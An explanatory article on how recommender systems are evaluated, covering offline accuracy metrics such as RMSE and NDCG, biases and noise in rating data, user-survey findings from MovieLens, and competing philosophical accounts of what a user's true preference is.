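# Beyond accuracy: measuring whether recommenders and other learning systems serve what their users want

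## How recommenders learn from users and how they are usually scored

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items for a particular user. Netflix uses one to pick films, Spotify to pick songs, and Amazon to pick products. Unlike a search engine, a recommender gets no typed query, so it has to infer what to show from records of what the user, and usually many others, did before. Engineers and researchers judge these systems by numerical scores, most of which measure how closely a system's output matches recorded behaviour. A high score may not mean that the system gives people what they want, which depends partly on what goes into the score.

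The field took shape in the early 1990s. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace it to Tapestry, an email filter from the Xerox PARC laboratory that drew on other readers' opinions, and to GroupLens, which in 1994 automated the idea for news postings. They also give the task its general form. Take a set of users $U$, a set of items $I$, and a function $f(u,i)$ for the utility of item $i$ to user $u$, that is, how much good the item does that user. The system recommends the item with the highest value:

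$$i'_u = \arg\max_{i \in I} f(u,i)$$

Nobody observes utility directly, so GroupLens and its many successors use a predicted star rating instead. The formula works just as well with another stand-in, and a company can add its own profit to the function.

### What the system learns from

Explicit feedback is an opinion that the user states deliberately, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers an opinion, such as a click, a purchase or the time spent watching. Short-video services rely heavily on implicit feedback. For example, *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) uses data from the video platform Kuaishou, where the main signal is the watch ratio, which is playing time divided by video length. Someone who spends 45 seconds on a 30-second clip produces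 a ratio of 1.5, and some of the algorithms in the study use that number as if it were a rating.

Zangerle and Bauer (2022), in *Evaluating Recommender Systems*, rate explicit feedback as more accurate than implicit feedback but scarcer, because people are reluctant to rate things and tend to do so when they feel strongly. Implicit feedback accumulates without any effort from the user, but it is mostly positive. A purchase suggests that the user likes the item, but a user who didn't buy it may simply never have come across it. Implicit feedback is also easy to misread. For example, the log may show a skipped song when a listener closed the music app because the bus had arrived.

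Most recommenders turn such records into predictions by collaborative filtering, which uses the choices of many people to predict the choices of one. The ratings form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, and the recommender predicts the missing ratings. The oldest method finds users whose past ratings resemble the target user's, called neighbours, and averages their ratings, giving closer neighbours more weight. For example, suppose Ana has not seen a film that Ben gave 5 stars and Carla gave 3. Ben's past ratings match Ana's exactly, while Carla agrees with her less often. If Ben has a weight of 1 and Carla 0.5, Ana's predicted rating is (1 × 5 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or about 4.3 stars. A later method, matrix factorisation, learns a short list of numbers for each user and each film, so that multiplying a user's list by a film's list entry by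 entry and adding the products gives a number close to the known rating. Neural networks extend the same idea. None of these methods requires information about the films themselves.

Much of the research on collaborative filtering uses data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender that the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. Visitors rate films, and the site predicts how many stars they would give to other films. The group publishes extracts of the ratings. An early extract holds 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, which covers about 6% of the possible user-film pairs, and a recent one holds 32 million ratings by 200,948 users. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 517 papers and found MovieLens among the most used dataset families. The data are convenient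 but slightly skewed, because the site showed users its "best bets" first and so good films collected more ratings than bad ones. Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues (2004), several of whom helped to build the site, pointed this out in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*. They also noted that few datasets at the time recorded which recommendations users were seeing when they rated.

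### The offline test

An offline test uses a log of past ratings or clicks instead of live users. The researcher hides part of the log, trains the recommender on the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden part. Herlocker and colleagues did this with the small MovieLens extract, withholding ten ratings from each of the 943 users and comparing the algorithm's predictions with the actual ratings.

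The log can be split at random or by date. A random split might put 80% of the records into training, 10% into a validation set for tuning and 10% into the final test. This is simple, but it can train the system on a user's December ratings and then test it on October's, so the prediction uses information from the future. A split by date avoids this, and Mancino and colleagues consider it closer to how a deployed system works.

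Offline testing is attractive because anyone with a public dataset can easily repeat the experiment and compare many algorithms on equal terms. Zangerle and Bauer cite a count of 117 recommender papers from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, of which more than 92% relied on offline experiments alone. Offline tests are also the norm in calibrated recommendation, a newer speciality that tries to match the mix of recommendations to the mix of a user's past interests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of this work, found offline tests in 88% of studies, experiments with recruited participants in 8% and a live test in one paper.

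All of this relies on using the hidden records as a proxy for the user's true preference, a substitution that *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) states formally. True preference here means everything the user would like, which no log contains.

### Three scores on five films

Suppose the hidden part of one user's log contains five film ratings. The table lists these ratings beside the system's predictions, with the films ordered by predicted rating.

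| Film | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | 4.0 | 2 | 4.00 |
| C | 3.5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| D | 3.0 | 3 | 0.00 |
| E | 2.5 | 4 | 2.25 |

**Root-mean-square error (RMSE)** measures how far the predicted ratings lie from the actual ones. With $T$ for the set of hidden ratings and $r(u,i)$ for the rating that user $u$ actually gave to item $i$,

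$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,i)\in T}\bigl(f(u,i)-r(u,i)\bigr)^2}$$

The squared errors add up to 8.75. Their mean is 1.75, and the square root of that is 1.32 stars. A lower score is better. Because the errors are squared, one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star, and film B alone contributes almost half of the total.

**Precision at k** ignores the size of the errors and looks at the top of the list:

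$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{\text{number of relevant items among the top } k}{k}$$

Evaluators must choose which ratings count as relevant, and for MovieLens they commonly choose 4 and 5. If a recommender's top three films are A, B and C, and the user gave only A and C a 4 or 5, precision at 3 is 2/3, or 0.67.

**Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG)** also takes the order into account. Each item brings a gain $g$, for instance its actual rating, and the formula divides the gain by a discount that grows with the position $j$ in the list:

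$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{g_j}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect list scores 1. The discounts for the first three places are 1, 1.58 and 2. The system's list gives 4/1 + 2/1.58 + 5/2 = 7.76. The best order starts with C, A and E, and gives 5/1 + 4/1.58 + 4/2 = 9.52. NDCG at 3 is therefore 0.82. If the gain is instead 1 for a relevant film and 0 for any other, the same list scores 0.70. Researchers use both versions, so two published NDCG figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same gains.

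The three scores respond differently to small changes in the example. Subtracting one star from every prediction worsens RMSE from 1.32 to 1.72 but leaves the other two scores unchanged, because the films stay in the same order. Swapping the predictions for B and C in the original table raises NDCG to 0.86 and improves RMSE to 1.07, but precision at 3 remains 0.67 because the top three films are the same.

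A real test averages over thousands of users and ranks far more than five films for each. The user never rated most of these films, so the researcher must choose whether to drop the unrated ones from the list or count them as misses. RMSE was the usual score for almost two decades and the basis of the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's rating predictions. Researchers adopted ranking scores as services began showing ranked lists. Parajuli and colleagues, for example, report NDCG for lists of 10, 20 and 100 items.

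### Live tests and engagement

A company with its own users can also run an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the current system (A) or an alternative (B), without telling them which, and compares their behavior. The usual measures are engagement (such as clicks, plays and time spent), sales, and the share of customers who stay. Click-through rate is the proportion of displayed recommendations that users click, and conversion rate is the proportion of those clicks that lead to a purchase or a viewing.

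Such tests are slow and need many users. Suppose 5% of users click under system A and the company wants a good chance of detecting a rise to 5.1%. By the usual rule of thumb for comparing two groups, it needs about 760,000 users in each. The tests also risk giving some customers a worse system. Companies therefore use offline scores to eliminate most candidates and test only the few that remain on live users, a process that *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes as a funnel. Offline scores thus determine which systems get a live trial, even at a company that trusts only live results.

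*Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026) describes both offline and live tests of sponsored search at Walmart, a task closely related to recommendation. The engineers used NDCG at 10 as their main offline score, with relevance grades from 0 to 4 as gains. They then ran the old and new versions side by side for two weeks, each on tens of millions of ad requests. All the live measures counted clicks or money.

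User studies fill some of the gap. Researchers give participants tasks to do with the recommender and ask about their satisfaction or trust. These studies collect opinions that a click log cannot contain, but the groups are small, repeating the work is expensive, and people may behave differently when they know someone is watching.

### How researchers have grouped the metrics

By 2004 recommender researchers had used more than a dozen metrics, and Herlocker and colleagues sorted those that measure accuracy into three classes. Predictive accuracy metrics, such as RMSE, measure how close predicted ratings are to actual ones, which matters most when a site shows users the predicted ratings. Classification accuracy metrics, such as precision, measure how often the system correctly separates good items from bad. Rank accuracy metrics, such as NDCG, measure how well the system's order matches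 the order the user would choose.

Their article also reports an experiment that grouped the metrics differently, and the two groupings are easy to confuse. They ran 432 variants of a neighbour-based algorithm on the small MovieLens extract and scored each variant with many metrics. The metrics fell into three clusters, and only metrics in the same cluster largely agreed on which variants were better. These clusters did not match the conceptual classes. One contained an error measure, a correlation and a classification measure, whose only common feature was that the researchers had computed them over all users' predictions pooled together. Averaging user by user gave a different ordering of the algorithms. The experiment covered one family of algorithms and one dataset, so the clusters may not hold elsewhere, but it does show that the averaging method can change which algorithm scores best.

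Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, took up this taxonomy fifteen years later, though they conflated the three classes with the three clusters. They also observed, more broadly, that existing metrics either evaluate the algorithm's output, as accuracy scores do, or quantify people's behaviour, as click rates do. These categories overlap, since a click rate in an A/B test depends on the list as well as on the person. Still, neither an accuracy score nor a click rate tracks how a user's preferences change, or whether the system keeps up. Rakova and Chowdhury called for hybrid metrics, which would depend on the interaction between user and algorithm and would treat the user's true preference as a function of both. By true preference they meant the actual, changeable preference that ratings and clicks record imperfectly. Their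 first example was the barrier to exit, the effort a user must make before the system recognises that the user's preference has changed.

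## Why an accurate prediction can be a poor recommendation

The complaint that accuracy scores miss what users want predates Rakova and Chowdhury's paper. McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006) argued in *Being accurate is not enough* that the field's narrow focus on accuracy was misguided and had even done harm, because the recommendations with the best scores are sometimes not the most useful ones. They called their arguments informal. The criticism came from insiders, since Konstan had co-written the 2004 article that sorted the accuracy metrics into classes. In a doctoral dissertation, *Meeting User Information Needs in Recommender Systems*, McNee (2006) added that people come to a recommender to find something new, so a good list depends on what they are looking for at the moment as well as on their general taste.

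Other researchers have since supplied experiments. The case against accuracy now has four premises:

1. The hidden records in an offline test are a biased sample of what users like.
2. The records are noisy, so below some level of error a further improvement means nothing.
3. Even a perfect prediction can be useless to the person who receives it.
4. Users judge recommenders differently from the way the scores rank them.

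If these claims are true, the system with the best accuracy score may not serve its users best. Defenders of accuracy have a reply to each, and some are good.

### Ratings are missing for a reason

People rate films they chose to watch, and they choose films they expect to like. The chance that a rating is missing therefore depends on what the rating would have been. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Earlier recommendations skew the data further, because users can only rate films they come across.

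Suppose Ana would like 20 of the 100 films on a small service. She watches and rates half of the films she would like, but only one in twenty of the others, so her log holds ten films she liked and four she didn't. A recommender that picked films at random would be right 20% of the time, but if it were tested only on the films she rated, its average precision would be 10/14, or 71%. Counting every unrated film as a miss makes the estimate too low. The random recommender scores 10%, and a good recommender is marked wrong whenever it suggests one of the ten films Ana would like but hasn't seen.

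The standard correction gives more weight to the kinds of record that rarely make it into the log. Let $O$ be the set of recorded user-item pairs, $v(u,i)$ the quantity of interest (here 1 if the user liked the film and 0 otherwise), and $p(u,i)$ the probability that the pair appears in the log, which researchers call its propensity. The corrected average is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{|U|\,|I|}\sum_{(u,i)\in O}\frac{v(u,i)}{p(u,i)}$$

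Each film that Ana liked had a propensity of 0.5, so it counts twice. Ten such films make 20 out of 100, which is the right answer. In practice, engineers don't know the propensities and have to estimate them. The correction also fails completely for items that had no chance of appearing in the log, because there is no record to weight. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) treats this as the core of the problem. A better recommender should find good items that users never saw, but reweighting the log cannot evaluate those items.

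Another remedy is to collect the missing judgments. This is expensive, but Parajuli and colleagues used two datasets for which researchers had already done it with a small group of users. For MovieLens, 51 active members said how interested they were in watching films that several algorithms had recommended. For KuaiRec, from the video platform Kuaishou, researchers showed 1,411 users almost all of 3,327 videos. The resulting table is 99.6% full, compared with 16.3% for the larger table used as the ordinary log.

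The team trained 45 recommenders, ranging from a plain popularity list to matrix factorisation, many of them with several cut-offs for what counts as positive feedback. This gave 97 systems for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec. They ranked the systems by NDCG twice, first with an ordinary test on hidden log records and then against the fuller judgments. If both tests measure how well a system matches users' preferences, the two rankings should agree, which is called convergent validity.

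They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of systems, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. The table shows the highest tau that any version of the ordinary test reached for five of the study's targets.

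| Fuller judgment | Length of list | Highest tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, "interested" or more | 10 | 0.12 | 56% |
| MovieLens, "very interested" | 10 | 0.29 | 65% |
| MovieLens, "very interested" | 100 | 0.43 | 72% |
| KuaiRec, watched at least 85% | 10 | −0.17 | 42% |
| KuaiRec, watched twice through | 10 | −0.19 | 41% |

The 0.43 is the study's highest figure for MovieLens, but the 0.29 is more relevant to most services because it concerns the ten films at the top of the list. The 97 systems form 4,656 pairs, and a tau of 0.29 means that the ordinary test put about 1,650 of those pairs in the wrong order. The best system by the fuller judgments, a matrix-factorisation model, came 40th in the version of the ordinary test that agreed most closely with those judgments, and no version placed it above 23rd.

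On KuaiRec, every tau in the study was negative, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59, so someone choosing between two of these systems would have done better, on average, to pick the one with the lower score.

Parajuli and colleagues suggest several causes for the reversal but don't separate their effects. Some algorithms treated watch ratios as ratings, the KuaiRec data could not be split by date because its tables do not preserve the order of events, and KuaiRec has far fewer users than MovieLens. The positive MovieLens result may also be partly an artefact, because the films the 51 members judged came from algorithms' lists and leaned towards popular titles. None of the 45 recommenders was a deep neural network, so the results may not apply to the systems large services run.

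The fuller judgments also have limits. Being interested in an unseen film is different from enjoying it, and watching a video twice is still only behaviour. On KuaiRec, the third-best system for the top ten was a baseline that adds a user's average to a video's average, so it ranks the videos in the same order for everybody. It scored 0.65 and the best system scored 0.67, which suggests the test doesn't measure personal taste very finely.

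The study also tested a correction that needs less computation. Each system ranked the hidden films among 1,000 others rather than among the whole catalogue. Popular films were more likely to be included in the 1,000, which is meant to offset the popularity of the films in the log. With the other settings unchanged, this correction raised tau from 0.26 to 0.29 for the top ten "very interested" films but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18 for the top hundred.

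Companies can defend offline tests on more practical grounds, because they use them only as a first screen. An inexpensive screen can put many candidates in the wrong order and still be worthwhile, as long as it keeps the good ones. The MovieLens results partly support this defence. Three variants of a linear model ranked third to fifth by the fuller judgments and took the top three places in the ordinary test. But a company that sent the top ten candidates from the ordinary test to a live trial would have dropped the two systems that ranked highest by the fuller judgments. On KuaiRec, the screen would have done worse than picking candidates at random.

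A recommender can be accurate across its whole catalogue but poor at ranking its own top picks. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of how well people forecast their own ratings, also compared MovieLens's predicted ratings with the ratings members later gave. Among the hundred films the site ranked highest for a member, the predictions put pairs of films in the right order 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The main sample has only 551 ratings, so the figure is rough. Members choose among these top-ranked films, but much of an overall accuracy score comes from the easier task of separating them from films the member would never consider.

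### Noise sets a floor under the error

People often rate the same film differently on different days, and no algorithm can match all of a user's ratings if they contradict each other. Bellogín, Said and de Vries (2014), in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, trace the idea of this limit to an email-based film recommender from 1995, whose developers argued that perfect prediction would never be possible. The limit got its name later, when Herlocker and colleagues asked whether the field was approaching a "magic barrier".

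The barrier follows from a simple model. Write each rating as the user's average opinion of the film plus an error that is zero on average:

$$r(u,i) = \mu(u,i) + \varepsilon(u,i)$$

Chen and colleagues use a similar model, and attribute the error to mood, the company and the evening on which the person watched the film, and to the difficulty of turning an experience into stars. Nobody can predict it before the viewing. The expected squared error of a prediction $f$ then splits into two parts, because the cross term averages out to zero:

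$$E\big[(f-r)^2\big] = (f-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

A better algorithm can shrink only the first part. The best possible algorithm always predicts $\mu$, and its RMSE, called the magic barrier, is the square root of the average variance of the errors.

To estimate the barrier, researchers ask people to rate the same films again. Suppose Ana rates three films 4, 5 and 2, and a month later gives them 3, 5 and 4. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, take the variance of each pair of ratings around its own mean, which gives 0.25, 0 and 1. The average is 0.42, and its square root, 0.65 stars, is the estimated barrier. Bellogín, Said and de Vries (2014) instead take the square root of the average squared difference between the two ratings, which gives 1.29 stars for the same data. With two ratings per film, the second formula always gives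 twice the result of the first. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the usual statistical estimate is 0.91 stars. A claim that a system has reached the barrier therefore depends heavily on the formula used.

Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, collected more repetitions by having 67 people rate trailers for films and television shows in five rounds, with other trailers in between to blur the memory of earlier answers. They found that only 35% of users kept to the same rating, about half used two different star values, and 15% used three or more. They then scored three artificial recommenders against each round. The ranking changed from round to round, and the recommender that predicted every person's average rating did not always come first, even though it could not be improved. The ranking of algorithms near the barrier therefore depends partly on chance.

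Jasberg and Sizov applied the inconsistency they had measured to the 2.8 million test ratings of the Netflix Prize and estimated the barrier, the lowest RMSE that such noisy ratings allow, at about 0.67 stars. The winning entry had an RMSE of 0.8567, so it could still have improved by roughly 20%. The estimate assumes that Netflix customers were about as inconsistent when rating films as 67 people were when rating trailers. If it is right, noise does limit accuracy, but it had not made further work on accuracy pointless by the time the contest ended.

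Some people's ratings are also noisier than others', so an average error partly reflects who the users are. In 2011, 306 members of the film site Moviepilot rated films they had rated before, giving 6,299 repeat ratings. Bellogín and colleagues found that members whose ratings varied less within a category such as a genre also tended to repeat their ratings more faithfully, with correlations of around 0.4 in magnitude. They then split all the site's users into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The same neighbour-based algorithm, trained on everyone, had an RMSE of 20.1 on a 100-point scale for the consistent half and 26.3 for the other. Some of that gap may not be noise, because a person who loves some horror films and hates others is hard to predict from genre but may have very steady opinions.

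One response is to remove suspicious ratings before training or testing. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (2025) takes this approach and notes that noise has still not received researchers' full attention. Filtering risks discarding real changes of taste, because a rating that breaks with a user's earlier pattern may be either a slip or the first sign of a new taste. Said and Bellogín list changes of taste among the causes of inconsistent ratings but, for convenience, treat all inconsistency as noise. That is reasonable when the aim is to find a limit on accuracy, but it would defeat the purpose of a metric like the barrier to exit, which is supposed to register such changes.

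Ratings also have two problems unrelated to random error. In earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, people shifted their ratings towards a predicted rating when the site displayed one, so a site can make its predictions look more accurate by showing them. Star ratings are also ordinal, which means they give an order but not the distances between ratings. The step from 2 to 3 stars may mean more to a user than the step from 4 to 5, but RMSE treats them as equal. The researcher Xavier Amatriain raised this objection in 2011, and Said and colleagues say it still applies.

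### The film the user would have found anyway

Suppose the data are complete and free of noise, and the system predicts every choice correctly. Jannach and Bauer (2020) point out in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* that a shop may still gain little from recommending a product the customer was going to buy anyway. The shop may even lose a sale, because the recommendation takes a place that another product could have had.

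The missing quantity is the difference that the recommendation makes:

$$\text{gain}(u,i) = P(u \text{ chooses } i \mid \text{recommended}) - P(u \text{ chooses } i \mid \text{not recommended})$$

Suppose Ana is waiting for the sequel to a favourite film. The probability that she watches it is 90% if the service recommends it and 88% if it doesn't. For a documentary she has never heard of, the figures are 30% and 5%. A system that ranks by predicted choice puts the sequel first, even though recommending it raises her chance of watching by only 2 percentage points, compared with 25 for the documentary. This gain can't be calculated from an ordinary log, which records what Ana did with the recommendation or without it, but never both. A company can estimate the gain by withholding the recommendation from a random group of users, though that doesn't establish whether the extra viewing does Ana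 any good.

Offline tests make this problem worse because the hidden records contain only items that the user already found. Said and colleagues note that a system gets no credit for suggesting something better, and that training a model to predict the next click ties it to the user's old path, including any detours. A recommender that let people find a suitable film in one step instead of five would score poorly at predicting the five clicks.

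The right recommendation also depends on the user's situation. Jannach and Bauer give the example of someone shopping for a product. Early on, the shopper needs alternatives to the item on the screen. Later, a few similar options are more helpful, and after that, perhaps accessories. The shopper needs a different list at each stage, although their tastes haven't changed.

This argument has limits. Jannach and Bauer list reminding people of things they already know as one purpose of recommenders, and reminders can save effort even when they don't change what people choose. Some services also display predicted ratings as information. An essay on the Netflix Prize in Communications of the ACM concedes that if the aim is to show people how much they might like a film, predictions should be as accurate as possible for every film. The objection is therefore strong for a system meant for discovery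 but weak for one that labels films the user has already picked out.

### Scores for diversity, novelty and serendipity

Researchers responded to this kind of criticism by scoring qualities that accuracy does not measure. The three best known are diversity, novelty and serendipity. Definitions vary, and the ones here come from *What Are We Optimizing For?* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Let $R$ be the recommended list.

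Diversity is the average distance $d$ between the items in the list:

$$\text{Diversity}(R) = \frac{1}{|R|(|R|-1)}\sum_{i\in R}\ \sum_{j\in R,\, j\neq i} d(i,j)$$

Sun and colleagues compute the distance between two films from the Tag Genome, a set of scores for how strongly various descriptions apply to each film. If the three pairs in a list of three films have distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the list's diversity is their average, 0.5.

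Novelty is high when few people have rated the items. With $n_i$ for the number of users who have rated item $i$,

$$\text{Novelty}(R) = \frac{1}{|R|\log_2|U|}\sum_{i\in R}\log_2\frac{|U|}{n_i}$$

On a site with 1,024 users, a film that 512 of them have rated contributes $\log_2 2 = 1$, and a film with only 4 ratings contributes $\log_2 256 = 8$. The average is 4.5 and the maximum is 10, so a list of these two films has a novelty of 0.45.

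Serendipity, in the everyday sense, is a pleasant surprise. The formula captures the surprise by finding, for each recommended item, the most similar item in the user's recent history $P$, here the last 100 films the user rated:

$$\text{Serendipity}(R) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\min_{j\in P} d(i,j)$$

Three films whose nearest neighbours in the user's history lie at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 give a serendipity of 0.4.

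A researcher can compute diversity, novelty and serendipity before any user has seen the list, so they are output metrics, like RMSE. Diversity depends on the list alone. Novelty also uses the number of ratings each item has from the whole community, so a film with four ratings counts as novel even for a person who knows it well. Serendipity does use the individual's history, but its formula doesn't measure whether the surprise is pleasant. A random draw from a large catalogue would tend to do well on all three, because most films are obscure and unlike one another. The scores therefore make sense only alongside some measure of whether people want the items.

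Newer metrics take more account of the individual. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) tests the validity of scores that compare the popularity of the recommended items with the popularity of what the user already likes. Such a score should capture the spread of popularity as well as the average. A user who enjoys both blockbusters and very obscure films can have the same average as one who likes only moderately popular films, but needs a different list. The score should also be stable, which is hard to achieve because histories and recommendation lists are often short. These scores compare the list with a fixed record of what the user liked, so they don't measure how the user responds to the list.

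### What 445 users thought of the lists

Between April and June 2023, Sun and colleagues emailed a survey to active MovieLens members. It reached 3,172 people, and 445 replied. Each respondent judged four lists of 12 personalised recommendations, three from deep-learning models and one from an older collaborative filtering method. The researchers had chosen the deep-learning models from a public leaderboard for accuracy on MovieLens data. For each list, respondents answered questions about seven qualities on a five-point scale. The table gives the average answers for five of these qualities, ordered by satisfaction.

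| Algorithm | Satisfaction | Accuracy as users saw it | Diversity | Novelty | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD (classic matrix factorisation) | 3.50 | 3.28 | 3.96 | 2.76 | 2.61 |
| NCF (deep) | 3.46 | 3.21 | 3.66 | 3.10 | 2.50 |
| User-based neighbours (classic) | 3.16 | 3.01 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.57 |
| GLocal-K (deep) | 3.14 | 2.88 | 3.43 | 3.61 | 2.36 |
| SSE-PT (deep) | 3.13 | 2.82 | 3.97 | 2.54 | 3.25 |
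| BERT4Rec (deep) | 3.12 | 2.81 | 3.66 | 2.97 | 2.67 |

SVD, a classic method, and NCF, a deep model, scored highest on user satisfaction, with no significant difference between them. The other classic method scored about as low as the three weaker deep models, so older methods were not consistently better than newer ones. High accuracy on a leaderboard did not guarantee that users would be satisfied.

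The formulas for diversity, novelty and serendipity did not match users' impressions well either. BERT4Rec's lists were the most diverse by the formula, but users ranked them fourth of six. SVD had higher computed serendipity than any deep model, yet users found the lists from SSE-PT, a deep model, far more surprising. NCF had the lowest computed novelty, but users ranked it second. Part of the mismatch may arise because the researchers computed the formulas on an older public dataset with lists of eight films, whereas respondents saw 12 films from models trained on more recent ratings.

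That set-up also limits what we can conclude about accuracy from the survey. Sun and colleagues didn't report each model's offline accuracy on the new ratings, and they reused the deep models' settings from earlier papers without retuning them. A model that ranked high on the leaderboard may have predicted these users' ratings less well. The respondents were active members who chose to answer, about 14% of those who received the email.

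Ranking the six algorithms by how accurate users found them gives the same order as ranking them by satisfaction, which supports the defenders of accuracy. No other quality in the table gives that order. SSE-PT, with the most surprising lists, came fifth in satisfaction, and GLocal-K, with the most novel ones, came fourth. Respondents rated accuracy and satisfaction for the same list on the same page, so a general liking for a list could have raised both ratings. Even so, these users cared a great deal whether the films matched their interests, and the offline score is a poor measure of that match.

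Their written comments also support this. Of the 294 people who described what they wanted from a recommender, 52 mentioned only accuracy. Another 54 wanted accuracy together with novelty, 12 with diversity, and 10 with serendipity. One hoped for a recommender that would "challenge my tastes without offending me". Another liked seeing familiar films on the list because they showed that the algorithm was on the right track and could be trusted with the unfamiliar ones. The gain formula would count these familiar films as wasted recommendations.

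Jannach and Bauer list eight earlier publications, one from Netflix, which indicate that offline results do not predict how well an algorithm works in practice. They still call the ability to predict relevance an important ingredient of any successful recommender, and they acknowledge that complex models have succeeded on services such as YouTube. But published reports of these successes rarely include the models' offline test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the offline gains contributed.

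Accuracy, in the sense of matching the user's interests, thus seems necessary for most purposes but not sufficient. An offline accuracy score is a weaker measure, because a system can match users' interests well and still score low, as the MovieLens winner in Parajuli and colleagues' study did.

### How far practice had changed by 2026

In 2025 Said and colleagues looked back at nearly fifteen years of such criticism and concluded that standard practice had changed little. They repeated the 2006 paper's central complaint almost word for word. The usual scores had changed, but most researchers were still tuning algorithms to historical data. They cite a review of papers from 2017 to 2022, which found that 32% used a single metric, over 70% used three or fewer, and nearly half used a single dataset. The reviewed papers focused on evaluation, where one would expect more care than usual, but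 the figures end three years before the critique.

Said and colleagues add a problem that agreeing on the right metric would not solve. Different software packages can give noticeably different scores for the same simple algorithm, even with matching settings. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, can also alter the results, and most studies report only one run. The variation from such choices is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper reports. Said and colleagues write as campaigners for reform, and they mention reviewers who objected to their human-focused work because it improved no algorithm. But many others share their diagnosis. Participants in a 2024 seminar on recommender evaluation at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, found major deficits in theory, reproducibility and the study of long-term effects.

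Academics once had to own a popular service to test recommenders with real users. POPROX, which Ekstrand helped develop, and Informfully make this testing easier, but researchers had not adopted these platforms consistently by 2025.

The 2026 work is more specific than the older criticism because it tests the evaluation methods themselves. It includes the comparison with fuller judgments, the audit of popularity metrics, and a MovieLens study from which Chen and colleagues draw two practical rules. Evaluators should score a recommender on the candidates it has to choose between, not on the whole catalogue, and should let it learn from each user's latest ratings before judging it. When Chen and colleagues used monthly snapshots that lacked those ratings, the trained recommenders looked worse than they were, which shows that careless evaluation can understate an algorithm's performance as well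 as overstate it.

Parajuli and colleagues found that no offline design worked best everywhere. The best choice changed with the target, which could be some interest in a film, strong interest, a video watched almost to the end, or a video watched twice. Before choosing a test, a researcher has to decide which of these, if any, is the preference the recommender should serve.

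## What a user's true preference could be

The targets in Parajuli and colleagues' study were either behaviour, such as watching a video twice, or answers to a question, such as "very interested". Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether behaviour and answers are a person's preference or only evidence of it. Their work offers at least five meanings of "true preference", and a recommender that serves users well under one meaning may serve them badly under another.

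### Five senses of preference

Revealed preference is the preference that an observer infers from what a person does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, so that economics could drop mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the idea remains influential. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call it behaviourism, the view that a preference is only a redescription of behaviour. They defend mentalism, which treats a preference as a real state of mind that nobody observes directly, much as physicists treat electrons. The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees, and in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) he calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". On his account, Jill prefers one thing to another if she ranks it higher after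 thinking about everything she takes to bear on their value. If mentalism is right, a recommender that learns from clicks can be misled about what its users prefer, because a click is only evidence of a preference. A strict behaviourist would deny that a click can misrepresent a preference, because on that view preferences consist only of choices.

Stated preference is what a person reports when asked. It includes survey answers and star ratings, although engineers often store ratings and clicks in the same log.

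A reflective preference is what a person endorses after thinking about it, and it is partly a preference about their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic analysis in 1971. Its main example, quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, is an addict who hates the addiction. The addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt contrasts this addict with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one they act on.

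Idealised preference is what a person would want if informed and clear-headed. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, calls these "true preferences". He separates them from "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. His later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than A. Ron's idealised preference is for A. Reflection alone wouldn't lead him to A, since he could think at length and still ask for B. Harsanyi admits that nobody can observe idealised preferences, which he calls theoretical constructs.

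In the fifth sense, people construct a preference as they choose. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, summarises two decades of experiments in which logically equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers. For example, people may choose one option over another but put a higher price on the rejected option when they value each separately. If neither method is obviously biased, people may have had no preference between the options until someone asked.

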